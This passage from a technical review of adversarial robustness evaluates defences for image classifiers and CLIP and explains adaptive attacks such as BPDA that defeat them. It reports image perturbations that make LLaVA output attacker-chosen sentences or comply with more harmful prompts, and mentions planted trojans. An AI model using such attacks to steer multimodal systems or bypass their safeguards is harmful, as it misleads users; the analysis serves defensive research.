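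Engstrom and colleagues also point to two differences from adversarial training. The cross-entropy term uses natural images, so nothing directly trains the network to label attacked images correctly. The training attack targets a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss, so it is weaker than it could be.

Their result applies to the networks that Kannan and colleagues released, which weren't the ones that produced the published 27.9%. But Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion across several settings. Two variants that need less computation, one pairing natural images with each other and the other penalising large logits, only made the attacker's optimisation harder. Adversarial logit pairing itself may add some robustness, particularly when combined with adversarial training, but much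 less than Kannan and colleagues claimed.

### Pulling the classes apart

A defender can also leave the displacement alone and increase the distance an attack has to cover. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, give each class j a learned prototype c_j in the space of activations. Their prototype conformity loss for an image with activations f and class y, out of K classes, is

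‖f − c_y‖ − (1/(K−1)) · Σ_{j≠y} ( ‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

The first term pulls the image towards its own prototype. The remaining terms push it away from the other prototypes and push the prototypes apart. The full training loss adds cross-entropy to these terms, and small side branches apply both losses at several earlier layers.

Mustafa and colleagues reason that an attack must fail if the closest activations from different classes are more than twice as far apart as an attack can move an activation. This is right, but their loss controls only the distance between activations, not how far an attack can move them. Suppose an image is 1 away from its own prototype and all other distances in the formula are 4. The loss is 1 − 8 = −7. Multiplying every activation and prototype by 10 lowers the loss to −70, but attacks then also move the activations ten times as far. This is the scale problem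 in reverse, because making the activations larger, rather than smaller, lowers the loss.

They report accuracies of 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100 under PGD with a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255, and call these significantly higher than earlier results. The CIFAR-10 figure doesn't look like an advance, because they cite 47% for adversarial training under white-box attack in their own review of earlier defences, although the networks and attacks may differ. The attacks they used (FGSM, two iterative versions of it, CW and PGD) also predate AutoAttack.

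### Why the penalty conflicts with classification

Recent work combines the penalty with full adversarial training and asks why it so often costs accuracy. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, begin with a simple version:

α · CE(p(x′), y) + β · CE(p(x), y) + γ · dist(z(x), z(x′))

The distance is cosine distance, and ten-step PGD on the cross-entropy produces x′. For over 40% of the network's parameters, the gradient of the penalty pointed in the opposite direction to the gradient of the two classification terms, so a step that reduced one loss tended to increase the other.

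The penalty is symmetric, so training can reduce it by moving either the attacked or the natural activations towards the other set. In the three-channel example, the natural cat at (2.0, 1.0, 0.2) and the attacked cat at the tie, (1.1, 1.0, 1.1), could each move a tenth of the way towards the other.

| Image | Lead of "cat" before | Lead after both move | Lead after only the attacked one moves |
|---|---|---|---|
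| Natural cat | 2.70 | 2.43 | 2.70 |
| Attacked cat | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The natural cat image loses exactly as much of its lead as the attacked one gains. To prevent this, Waseda and colleagues use a stop-gradient, which treats z(x) as a constant when computing the gradient of the penalty. The penalty then pulls only on the attacked activations. In a real network, both images pass through the same weights, so z(x) can still change as a side effect. When Waseda and colleagues trained with only the other half of the penalty, which pulls natural activations towards attacked ones, it conflicted strongly with classification.

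They trace a second problem to batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using its mean and spread over a batch of images, then apply a learned scale and offset. Natural and attacked images have different means and spreads, so statistics computed from a mixture of the two suit neither. They therefore train two sets of these layers, one for each kind of image, and share all other weights. At test time the network uses the set for attacked images on every input, so it doesn't need to detect attacks.

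The next table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255. WideResNet means WideResNet-34-10.

| Penalty | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 82.93% | 46.50% | 86.25% | 41.17% |
| With stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 86.60% | 42.04% |
| With separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 87.13% | 47.31% |
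| With both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 88.27% | 47.98% |

Separate normalisation accounts for most of the robust accuracy, especially in the wider network. Removing the gradient conflict doesn't reliably help by itself. In the ResNet-18, the stop-gradient raised the similarity between the two gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, yet accuracy fell slightly on both clean and attacked images. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient also weakens the penalty, so natural and attacked activations drift further apart and the normalisation problem gets worse.

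The normalisation layers strongly affect robustness. Waseda and colleagues switched a trained ResNet-18 to the set of normalisation layers trained on natural images, keeping all the convolutional filters the same. Clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84%, but accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

The complete method, AR-AT, applies the penalty to every ReLU output in the last stage of the network. It also passes z(x′) through a small extra network that predicts z(x), which makes training more stable. Penalising only the penultimate layer worked nearly as well. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 51.78% instead of 52.13%, and clean accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

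### Less movement doesn't mean more robustness

Waseda and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the penultimate activations of natural and attacked images in several ResNet-18 networks. A similarity of 1 means the attack didn't change the direction of z. LBGAT, one of the methods in the table, trains a network so that its output on attacked images matches the output of a separate, conventionally trained network on natural images.

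| Training method | Cosine similarity | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 0.9985 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| TRADES | 0.9693 | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| AR-AT | 0.9450 | 87.82% | 49.02% |
| Adversarial training | 0.9423 | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| MART | 0.9390 | 82.15% | 47.83% |
| LBGAT | 0.9236 | 85.00% | 48.85% |

The simple penalty almost stopped the activations from turning, but four networks whose activations moved more were more robust. AR-AT and plain adversarial training have nearly the same similarity, yet their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 6.6 points. With the simple penalty, the activations of natural images from different classes were also harder to tell apart. If the classes are close together, a very small movement is enough to change the label, as the bound on displacement implies.

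AR-AT mainly improves clean accuracy. It beats TRADES by 6.6 points on clean images but by only 0.5 under attack, which is about as much as AR-AT's own results vary between training runs. On the WideResNet, AR-AT is less robust than TRADES, with 50.77% accuracy under attack compared with 51.75%. Averaging the weights during training raised AR-AT's figure to 54.03%, but the baselines in that comparison didn't use weight averaging.

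The large lead over plain adversarial training is probably due partly to a weak baseline. Bai and colleagues measured 46.58% accuracy under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint, over four points higher than the baseline's 42.42% here.

### Keeping CLIP's embedding in place

AR-AT relies on batch normalisation, so it doesn't apply directly to transformers, which generally use layer normalisation. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, developed a penalty for CLIP's image encoder, a vision transformer. Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and fine-tunes a second copy φ to minimise

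L(x) = max over allowed x′ of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

The loss needs no labels or text. Unlike an attack on cross-entropy, the inner attack maximises the distance directly, so it searches for the images that violate the constraint most.

The frozen target also deals with two of the problems above. Shrinking the new embeddings would increase the loss by moving them away from the old ones, and natural embeddings can't drift towards attacked ones because the target never moves.

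The unmodified image x is itself an allowed x′, so L limits both how far fine-tuning moves the embedding of x and how far an attack can move it afterwards. The new embeddings of x and of any allowed x′ are within √L of the old embedding of x, so by the triangle inequality no attack can move the new embedding by more than 2√L. This bound holds only if L is the true maximum, which ten steps of PGD only approximate.

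Schlarmann and colleagues prove that replacing the old embedding with the new one changes the image's cosine similarity with each class's text vector by at most

2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

If the old embedding has length 10 and the new one is 0.5 away from it, no similarity changes by more than 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 keeps its lead. The same inequality holds with φ(x′) in place of φ(x), so it covers attacked images too.

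The main alternative, TeCoA, uses ordinary adversarial training with ImageNet's class names as the text. Its loss depends only on the angles between vectors, so training can freely change the length of each image embedding. These changes don't affect CLIP's own classifications, but they can disrupt LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder and uses the embeddings without normalizing their length.

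Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder on ImageNet images for two epochs, which used about 0.2% as much compute as CLIP's original training. They then ran the first two attacks in AutoAttack, with 100 steps each. The zero-shot columns show averages over 13 datasets that neither method trained on.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
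|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is much more robust on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. On the other datasets, FARE's advantage is again mostly in clean accuracy, where it leads by about seven points at either training budget. Under attacks of size 4/255, the two methods are nearly equal in robust accuracy when trained with the larger budget, and TeCoA is 6.5 points ahead when both are trained with the smaller one.

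The benefit carries over to LLaVA without retraining the language model. On four captioning and question-answering datasets, LLaVA's average score on clean images was 76.2 with the original encoder, 55.2 with TeCoA and 65.0 with FARE, both trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the scores were 1.0, 24.0 and 26.3, respectively.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output six sentences chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 images for each sentence. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps because it was much less successful with 500. It succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, so their description "completely robust" is slightly too strong.

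In a preliminary test with 40 harmful prompts, LLaVA complied with 24 using the original encoder and 15 using FARE when the image was attacked at 16/255. Without a perturbation, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively.

### Adding noise to channel statistics

In *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure the shift differently. For each image, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations in each channel's grid. In an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, μ and σ both varied less across attacked images than across natural ones.

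They also offer a proof that this should happen with high probability, but the measurement is better evidence. The proof assumes that every attacked image is a weighted average of natural images and that the attack leaves the overall mean unchanged, and both assumptions are questionable. It also treats the statistics as linear functions of the input, although hidden activations are not linear in the input.

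Their module, FSU, tries to restore the lost variation with random noise. For each batch it computes S_μ and S_σ, the standard deviations of μ and σ across the images, and draws two random numbers e₁ and e₂ from a standard normal distribution for each image and channel. It then computes

μ̂ = μ + α · e₁ · S_μ

σ̂ = σ + β · e₂ · S_σ

and replaces each value a in the grid with σ̂ · (a − μ)/σ + μ̂.

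The new grid has a mean of exactly μ̂. When testing on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues put the module right after the last block of a ResNet-18, just before the network averages each grid. In that position σ̂ has no effect on z, and FSU only adds noise to every entry of z. With α = 1, their usual setting, the noise in each channel is as large as the channel's variation across images.

The noise makes the activations more varied, but it is independent of the image, so it can't restore the differences that an attack removed. It can still undo an attack that has only just crossed the decision boundary. In the three-channel example, suppose half the natural images are cats at (2.0, 1.0, 0.2) and half are dogs at (0.3, 1.0, 2.0). The noise then changes the gap between the logits by about 1.86 in a typical draw. A fresh draw restores the label "cat" about half the time if the attacked cat is barely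 past the boundary, but only about 8% of the time if it is at the centre of the dog cluster. The noise also makes the network classify about 7% of natural cats as dogs, though in a real network it can average out over many more channels.

For a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, reported accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 5.27% to 68.98%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.24% to 91.56%. But the attack was weak, because each step was a tenth of the perturbation budget, and ten such steps can't move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. MAIL-TRADES, an adversarially trained network, had 60.8% accuracy under the same attack but 51.53% under PGD-20.

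Under CW, adding FSU at test time to a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation raised accuracy from 0.1% to 81.0%, close to its clean accuracy of 84.5%. On CIFAR-100, another network was 59.0% accurate under CW and 58.8% on clean images. Wang and colleagues leave these results for future study, but the noise probably explains them. CW looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and they ran it on the noisy network. A single draw of the noise can make the network mislabel an almost unmodified image, and CW would count that as a success. With a fresh draw, the network labels the image about as accurately as any natural one.

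An attacker should therefore average the gradient over many random draws, as the attacks that defeated stochastic activation pruning did, and count an attack as successful only if it works on most new draws. Wang and colleagues did not test FSU against such an attack, so their figures for the noisy networks are weak evidence of robustness.

Wang and colleagues also use FSU to fine-tune networks. In this version, the noise can push each statistic only in the direction the attack already moved it, so the network trains on exaggerated attacks. They tried 15 noise settings on MAIL-TRADES, and its accuracy under AutoAttack went from 46.82% before fine-tuning to between 45.41% and 47.10% after. The best gain, 0.28 percentage points, is too small to distinguish from chance, especially after choosing among 15 settings. They acknowledge that the improvement is very limited.

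### Attacking the hidden layers during training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations directly. Let h(x) be the output of some hidden layer and g the rest of the network. The training problem becomes

min over parameters of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of CE(g(h(x) + δ), y) ]

At the penultimate layer, g is linear, so the worst perturbation is easy to calculate. For the cat, the worst perturbation with r = 1 lowers the lead from 2.70 to 0.58. Training at this layer therefore rewards a larger distance to the decision boundary, while a displacement penalty trains the earlier layers to move z less.

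The scale of the activations matters here too. If the network multiplies z by 10 and divides the last layer's weights by 10, a perturbation of r = 1 lowers the cat's lead by only 0.21. The perturbation budget has to grow with their scale, or training can weaken the perturbation's effect by enlarging the activations.

For image classifiers, *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* applied such perturbations to networks that were already adversarially trained. It reports that this raised robust accuracy by about 4 to 6% and clean accuracy by about 1% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The results date from 2019, before AutoAttack, and the paper's own attack performs about as well as PGD, so the gains may be smaller under today's standard tests.

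A perturbation applied to hidden activations doesn't have to correspond to any real image. Training on such perturbations can waste effort on activations that no attacker could produce, but it may also prepare a network for attacks that the training program can't generate. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tests the second possibility on ImageNet classification and two language tasks. It compares how well latent and ordinary adversarial training protect a network against new kinds of attack and against trojans, which are hidden triggers that the experimenters planted in the network.

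A third group of networks trains with random hidden perturbations of the same size. This control separates the effect of searching for harmful directions in the activations from the effect of adding any noise. The comparison also varies the perturbation size and includes both clean and robust performance, so a method can't appear better merely by giving up more clean accuracy.

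## Can the change be undone when the network is used?

A defence can correct the activations of each image as it arrives. This often works well against attackers who don't know about the correction, but those who do have usually removed most of the gain. Some networks were less robust with the correction than without it.

### Removing the channels that moved most

The masks in CAS and CIFS depend on a predicted class. Ozfatura and colleagues instead look at how much each channel changes when the image changes slightly. Their first experiment assumes an oracle that has both the attacked image x′ and the original x. For each channel, the oracle computes

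σ_i = |z_i(x′) − z_i(x)|

It then sets the 50 channels (out of 512) with the largest σ_i to zero, and the last layer classifies the input from the remaining channels. The next table shows the results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Mask during training | Mask at test time | PGD-20 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 47.33% | 84.68% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.63% | 83.18% |
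| Yes | No | 44.66% | 80.31% |
| No | Yes | 39.3% | 84.54% |

When the network is trained and tested with the mask, which removes the channels that moved most under attack, it is almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. But applying the mask to a network trained without it lowers robust accuracy by 8 points. Removing these channels should have helped this network too if they were simply the ones causing the errors.

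The three-channel example shows how removing the channels that moved most can do harm. If an attack lowers the cat image's first channel from 2.0 to 1.2 and raises the third from 0.2 to 0.8, "cat" still leads by 1.3 to 0.7, so the attack has failed. The oracle then removes the first channel because it moved most. But that channel also had the most evidence for "cat", so "dog" now wins by 1.3 to 0.1.

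Ozfatura and colleagues explain the drop differently. They suggest that a network trained without the mask memorises unstable activations, while training with the mask makes it focus on activations that clean and attacked images share.

### What the oracle's mask gives away

The oracle needs the clean image to compute the mask, so the 81.63% does not estimate the robustness a real defence could reach. A defender who had the clean image could classify it with the ordinary network, which would be right 84.68% of the time.

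The mask may also reveal which class is correct. Suppose that in the earlier hypothetical network, with 50 channels for each of ten classes, an attack always changes the true class's channels most. The oracle then removes exactly those 50. If the last layer gave each class a weight of −1 on its own channels and 0 on all the others, the true class would score 0, because its channels are blank, and every other class with any active channel would score below 0. The network would get the right answer just from which channels are missing.

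A real network probably wouldn't learn anything this extreme, but training with the mask rewards it for using any information the mask reveals. Training without the mask provides no such reward, which is consistent with the poor result of the network trained that way. The information leaks from the attack as well as from the clean image, because PGD uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so which channels move most depends on that label.

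The clean accuracies also suggest that the mask leaks the class. On CIFAR-100, an oracle that removed 75 channels raised clean accuracy from 58.97% to 69.9%. Ozfatura and colleagues applied the same mask to the clean image as to its attacked version, so the mask could have revealed the class there too. The mask might also have improved training in some other way. To test for a leak, one could train a classifier on the masks alone and measure its accuracy.

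### Shrinking the activations without the original image

A usable defence has only the image it receives. Ozfatura and colleagues assume that attacks add false activations, so they search near the received image for one with a smaller total activation. They call this search a compressive counter-adversarial attack. It starts with x̂⁽⁰⁾ = x′ and repeats

x̂⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x̂⁽ᵗ⁾ − α · sign(∇ₓ ‖z(x̂⁽ᵗ⁾)‖₁) )

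‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z. In a ResNet-18, no entry of z is negative, so this is the sum of the entries. Π keeps the corrected image within 8/255 of the received image. The search takes ten steps of 2/255. It needs neither a label nor a predicted class, so there is no auxiliary classifier to fool.

Lowering the total doesn't necessarily correct the label. In the example with activations (2.0, 1.0, 2.2), "dog" leads "cat" by 0.3. Halving all three activations only halves the lead, and subtracting the same amount from each leaves it unchanged. "Cat" wins only if the third channel falls by at least 0.2 more than the first. This could happen if activations created by a small perturbation are also easier to remove with another small perturbation, but lowering ‖z‖₁ does not in itself favour removing them.

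The assumption about false activations is also less well supported for adversarially trained networks than for normally trained ones. Bai and colleagues found that adversarial training had already narrowed the gap in activation magnitude between natural and attacked images.

The defence can use the corrected image in two ways. Latent masking compares z before and after the correction and removes the channels that changed most. Latent compression classifies the corrected image directly.

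| Dataset | Method | PGD-20 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 47.33% | 84.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent masking | 63.4% | 82.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent compression | 54.63% | 82% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 23.87% | 58.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent masking | 28.59% | 57.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent compression | 29.3% | 57.58% |

On CIFAR-10, latent masking and latent compression both beat the 51.23% that Yan and colleagues reported for CIFS. The comparison with adversarial training isn't entirely fair, though, because both methods use label smoothing and the adversarial training baseline doesn't. Label smoothing trains the network to give the true class a probability slightly below one. Latent masking's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied from 55.1% to 63.4% across four smoothing settings, so some of the gain may come from the smoothing.

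Part of latent masking's gain on CIFAR-100 comes from less overfitting. At the best checkpoints, its advantage over adversarial training falls from about 5 points to about 2.4. On CIFAR-10, it keeps its advantage, with 67.1% compared to 49.3% for adversarial training.

Ozfatura and colleagues also checked whether the correction brings z back towards its original value. For four images, they measured the cosine similarity between z and the clean image's activations. The correction raised it from 0.84 to 0.93 for a frog, from 0.80 to 0.95 and from 0.91 to 0.94 for two cats, and from 0.88 to 0.99 for a deer. But they chose images that the network misclassified under attack and classified correctly after the correction, so these numbers don't show how often the correction works.

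### Correcting an image without damaging it

The attacker can move a colour value by up to 8 steps, and the correction can move it another 8 in the same direction, so the corrected image can be twice as far from the original as the attack's budget allows. Ozfatura and colleagues point out that this could damage useful features as well as false ones.

They tested this with another oracle, which clips the corrected image to within 8/255 of the original. Latent compression then reached 82% accuracy under PGD-20 and 85.11% on clean images. They conclude that the method's main limitation is that its corrected images exceed this 8/255 budget.

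This oracle gives away information too. If an attack raises a colour value by the full 8 steps, the clipping stops the correction from raising it further, so any change must lower the value, which starts to undo the attack. The high accuracy may come from this information rather than from staying within the budget.

A more practical version clips around the original only during training, when the original is available. With an extra margin of 1/255, it achieved 59.87% accuracy under PGD-20 and 88.78% on clean images, both higher than with ordinary adversarial training. This is unusual, because most defences reduce clean accuracy somewhat while improving robustness.

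All these figures depend on how well PGD can attack the correction. Doubling the number of steps to 40 lowered latent masking's accuracy only from 63.4% to 62.87%, but extra steps do little to help an attack that follows the wrong gradient. Ozfatura and colleagues describe no attack that accounts for the correction step, so the true robust accuracy could be much lower than 63.4%.

### Attacking the correction step

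An attacker who knows about the correction wants an image that the network still misclassifies after the correction is applied. The exact gradient through the correction is hard to compute because each correction step itself contains a gradient, and the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

A common solution is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the correction as usual, computes the gradient of the loss at the corrected image, and applies that gradient to the uncorrected image as if the two were the same. This gradient is approximate but often good enough.

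*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) uses BPDA and other attacks to re-evaluate nine defences that adapt to each input. Some of the defences change the image before classifying it, and others change the network's parameters or activations. The attacker knew everything about each defence except the state of its random number generator. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, or at 2/255 for closed-loop control.

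| Defence | What it changes | Inference time | Earlier evaluation | Re-evaluation | Same network without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | Activations | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hedge Defense | Image | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-adversary | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | Image | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
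| Discriminator-guided repair | Image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| AID-purifier | Image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purification | Image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Score-based purification | Image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell by about 5 to 52 points. Five of the defences ran on networks that were already robust. None of the five improved on its network, and four made it slightly worse. The other defences added some robustness to networks that had little or none, but the best of them, at 33.7%, did worse than ordinary adversarial training and made inference 176 times slower.

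Of the nine defences, closed-loop control comes closest to correcting z directly. It adds an offset to the activations at each layer and adjusts the offsets by gradient descent until the activations fit a simpler model of natural ones. The original evaluation used attacks made against the network without the defence. It reported 50% accuracy, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they reproduced it.

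An adaptive attack only has to make the final label wrong, whatever the offsets are, though the developers had argued that it would have to drive the offsets to zero. Croce and colleagues treated the final offsets as constants and computed the gradient through the network with those offsets added. PGD with this approximation lowered accuracy to 9.5%, and the self-adjusting version of PGD lowered it to 5.6%.

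Testing a defense only with attacks on the undefended network can overstate its robustness, as AID-purifier shows. It uses a second network to estimate from the hidden activations how likely it is that an image has been attacked, then changes the image to lower that estimate. Purification raised accuracy from 49.3% to 56.0% against attacks built on the classifier alone, but accuracy fell to 43.8% when the attacks targeted the whole system.

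Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness when an evaluator builds perturbations on one network and tests them on another. By default, it returns the original image if its attack fails, so on a robust network many of the "attacked" images are unmodified. The stable neural ODE had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack images made on the underlying network. Its accuracy was 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead kept the perturbations that raised the loss most, even if they hadn't changed the predicted label.

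Croce and colleagues didn't test Ozfatura and colleagues' method, but they attacked self-supervised purification, which also corrects the image over several steps, and their attack could be adapted to Ozfatura and colleagues' method. It averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the gradient at the last one, and reduced accuracy from 51.02% to 3.7%. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising, partly because a correction that requires extra computation from the defender might require even more from the attacker.

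### Counterattacks for CLIP

Recent work of this kind has concentrated on CLIP, where correcting each image avoids the expense of adversarial training. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which push the image's embedding away from wherever the attacker left it. With f as CLIP's image encoder, the correction δ solves

maximise ‖f(x′ + δ) − f(x′)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

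The objective doesn't specify a direction, so the correction could in principle move the embedding further from the true class. It could also harm clean images, so TTC first tries to identify the images that need it. Xing and colleagues found that small random noise moves the embeddings of PGD-attacked images unusually little, an effect they call "false stability". TTC therefore adds noise to each image and runs the counterattack only if the embedding moves by less than 20% of its length.

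Across 16 datasets attacked with ten-step PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy under attack from 2.70% to 39.17%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, a version of TTC with more steps raised accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 20.63% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.99%. Clean accuracy fell much more on some datasets, such as ImageNet, where it dropped from 59.69% to 34.00%. TTC also works with adversarially trained encoders. With FARE, it raised accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 20.00% to 33.85%.

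The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's parameters but not the counterattack. An attacker who knew both could look for perturbations that change the label without producing false stability. TTC would then add only its random noise, and noise alone left CLIP with 3.86% accuracy at 1/255. Xing and colleagues describe another adaptive attack, which approximates the counterattack by a single step and differentiates through that step, but report no results for this attack.

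### Stronger attacks on the counterattacks

TTC also has low accuracy against ordinary attacks with more steps. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, measured 6.8% average accuracy for TTC on ten datasets under PGD-100 at 4/255. Their method, MAC, makes a slightly transformed copy of the image and counterattacks both versions. It measures how far another random transformation moves each version's embedding, and applies a stronger correction when the movement is larger. It then averages the class scores.

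The table compares MAC with TTC and with R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompts for each image. The last column gives results for an attack that uses BPDA to account for MAC.

| Defence | PGD-100 | CW | DI²-FGSM | Attack designed for MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 6.8% | 42.3% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| R-TPT | 37.5% | 41.4% | 20.8% | 36.2% |
| MAC | 45.2% | 47.5% | 21.3% | 17.5% |

MAC loses about three fifths of its robust accuracy when the attack is designed to counter it. Kim and Um stress that MAC still beats TTC in the last column, but the attack there targets MAC, so the column doesn't show how TTC or R-TPT would do against attacks designed for them.

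DI²-FGSM lowers MAC's accuracy to 21.3% without using any information about MAC. This attack randomly transforms the image at each step, which favours perturbations that still work after a transformation. MAC relies on transformations to weaken the attack, which may be why its accuracy is so much lower than under PGD-100. MAC is fast, though, taking 0.14 seconds per image compared with 0.06 for undefended CLIP and 6.73 for R-TPT.

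*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects the embedding instead of the image. It compares the embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies of the image. If the differences point in nearly the same direction, it shifts the original embedding by seven times the average difference. Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC's average accuracy on 13 datasets was 80.94%, compared with 19.74% for TTC.

ATAC is often more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, its accuracy was 16.45% on clean images and 65.55% on attacked ones. The extra information about the country must come from the perturbation, which, like the oracle's mask, was chosen using the true label. A correction that reverses the attack and overshoots could therefore find the right class even when CLIP misclassifies the clean image.

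Su and Balogh say that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, but report that it still beats earlier defences when they limit or remove the flaw. Against 4/255 attacks designed for the defence, TTC and ATAC lost most of their robustness, though ATAC kept more than the other defences they tested.

### Does the attacker know about the defence?

Newer variants mostly change when the correction is applied and how strong it is. *FPT-Noise* (2025) chooses the amount of noise for each image, and reports that average accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 0.07% to 56.86%. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) changes the rule for deciding which images to correct. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that earlier defences get much worse as attacks get stronger. It sets the strength of the correction by comparing how far weak and strong noise move the embedding.

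Many of the published figures are for an attacker who doesn't know about the correction. *Beyond False Stability* builds its attacks on undefended CLIP and notes that the evaluations of TTC and R-TPT do the same. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) argues that such an attacker is realistic, because CLIP's parameters are public while a company would usually keep its defences private. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which proposes another variant of TTC, acknowledges that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them.

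The assumption is reasonable for an attacker who prepares images in advance and never sees how the system responds. But it means these accuracies can't be compared with those for adversarially trained networks, which are tested against an attacker who knows the whole system. Protection is also weaker if the attacker can send images to the system and see the labels. Croce and colleagues attacked the anti-adversary defence this way, using up to 10,000 queries per image and no knowledge of the network or the defence. Accuracy fell to 66.6%, the same as without the defence.
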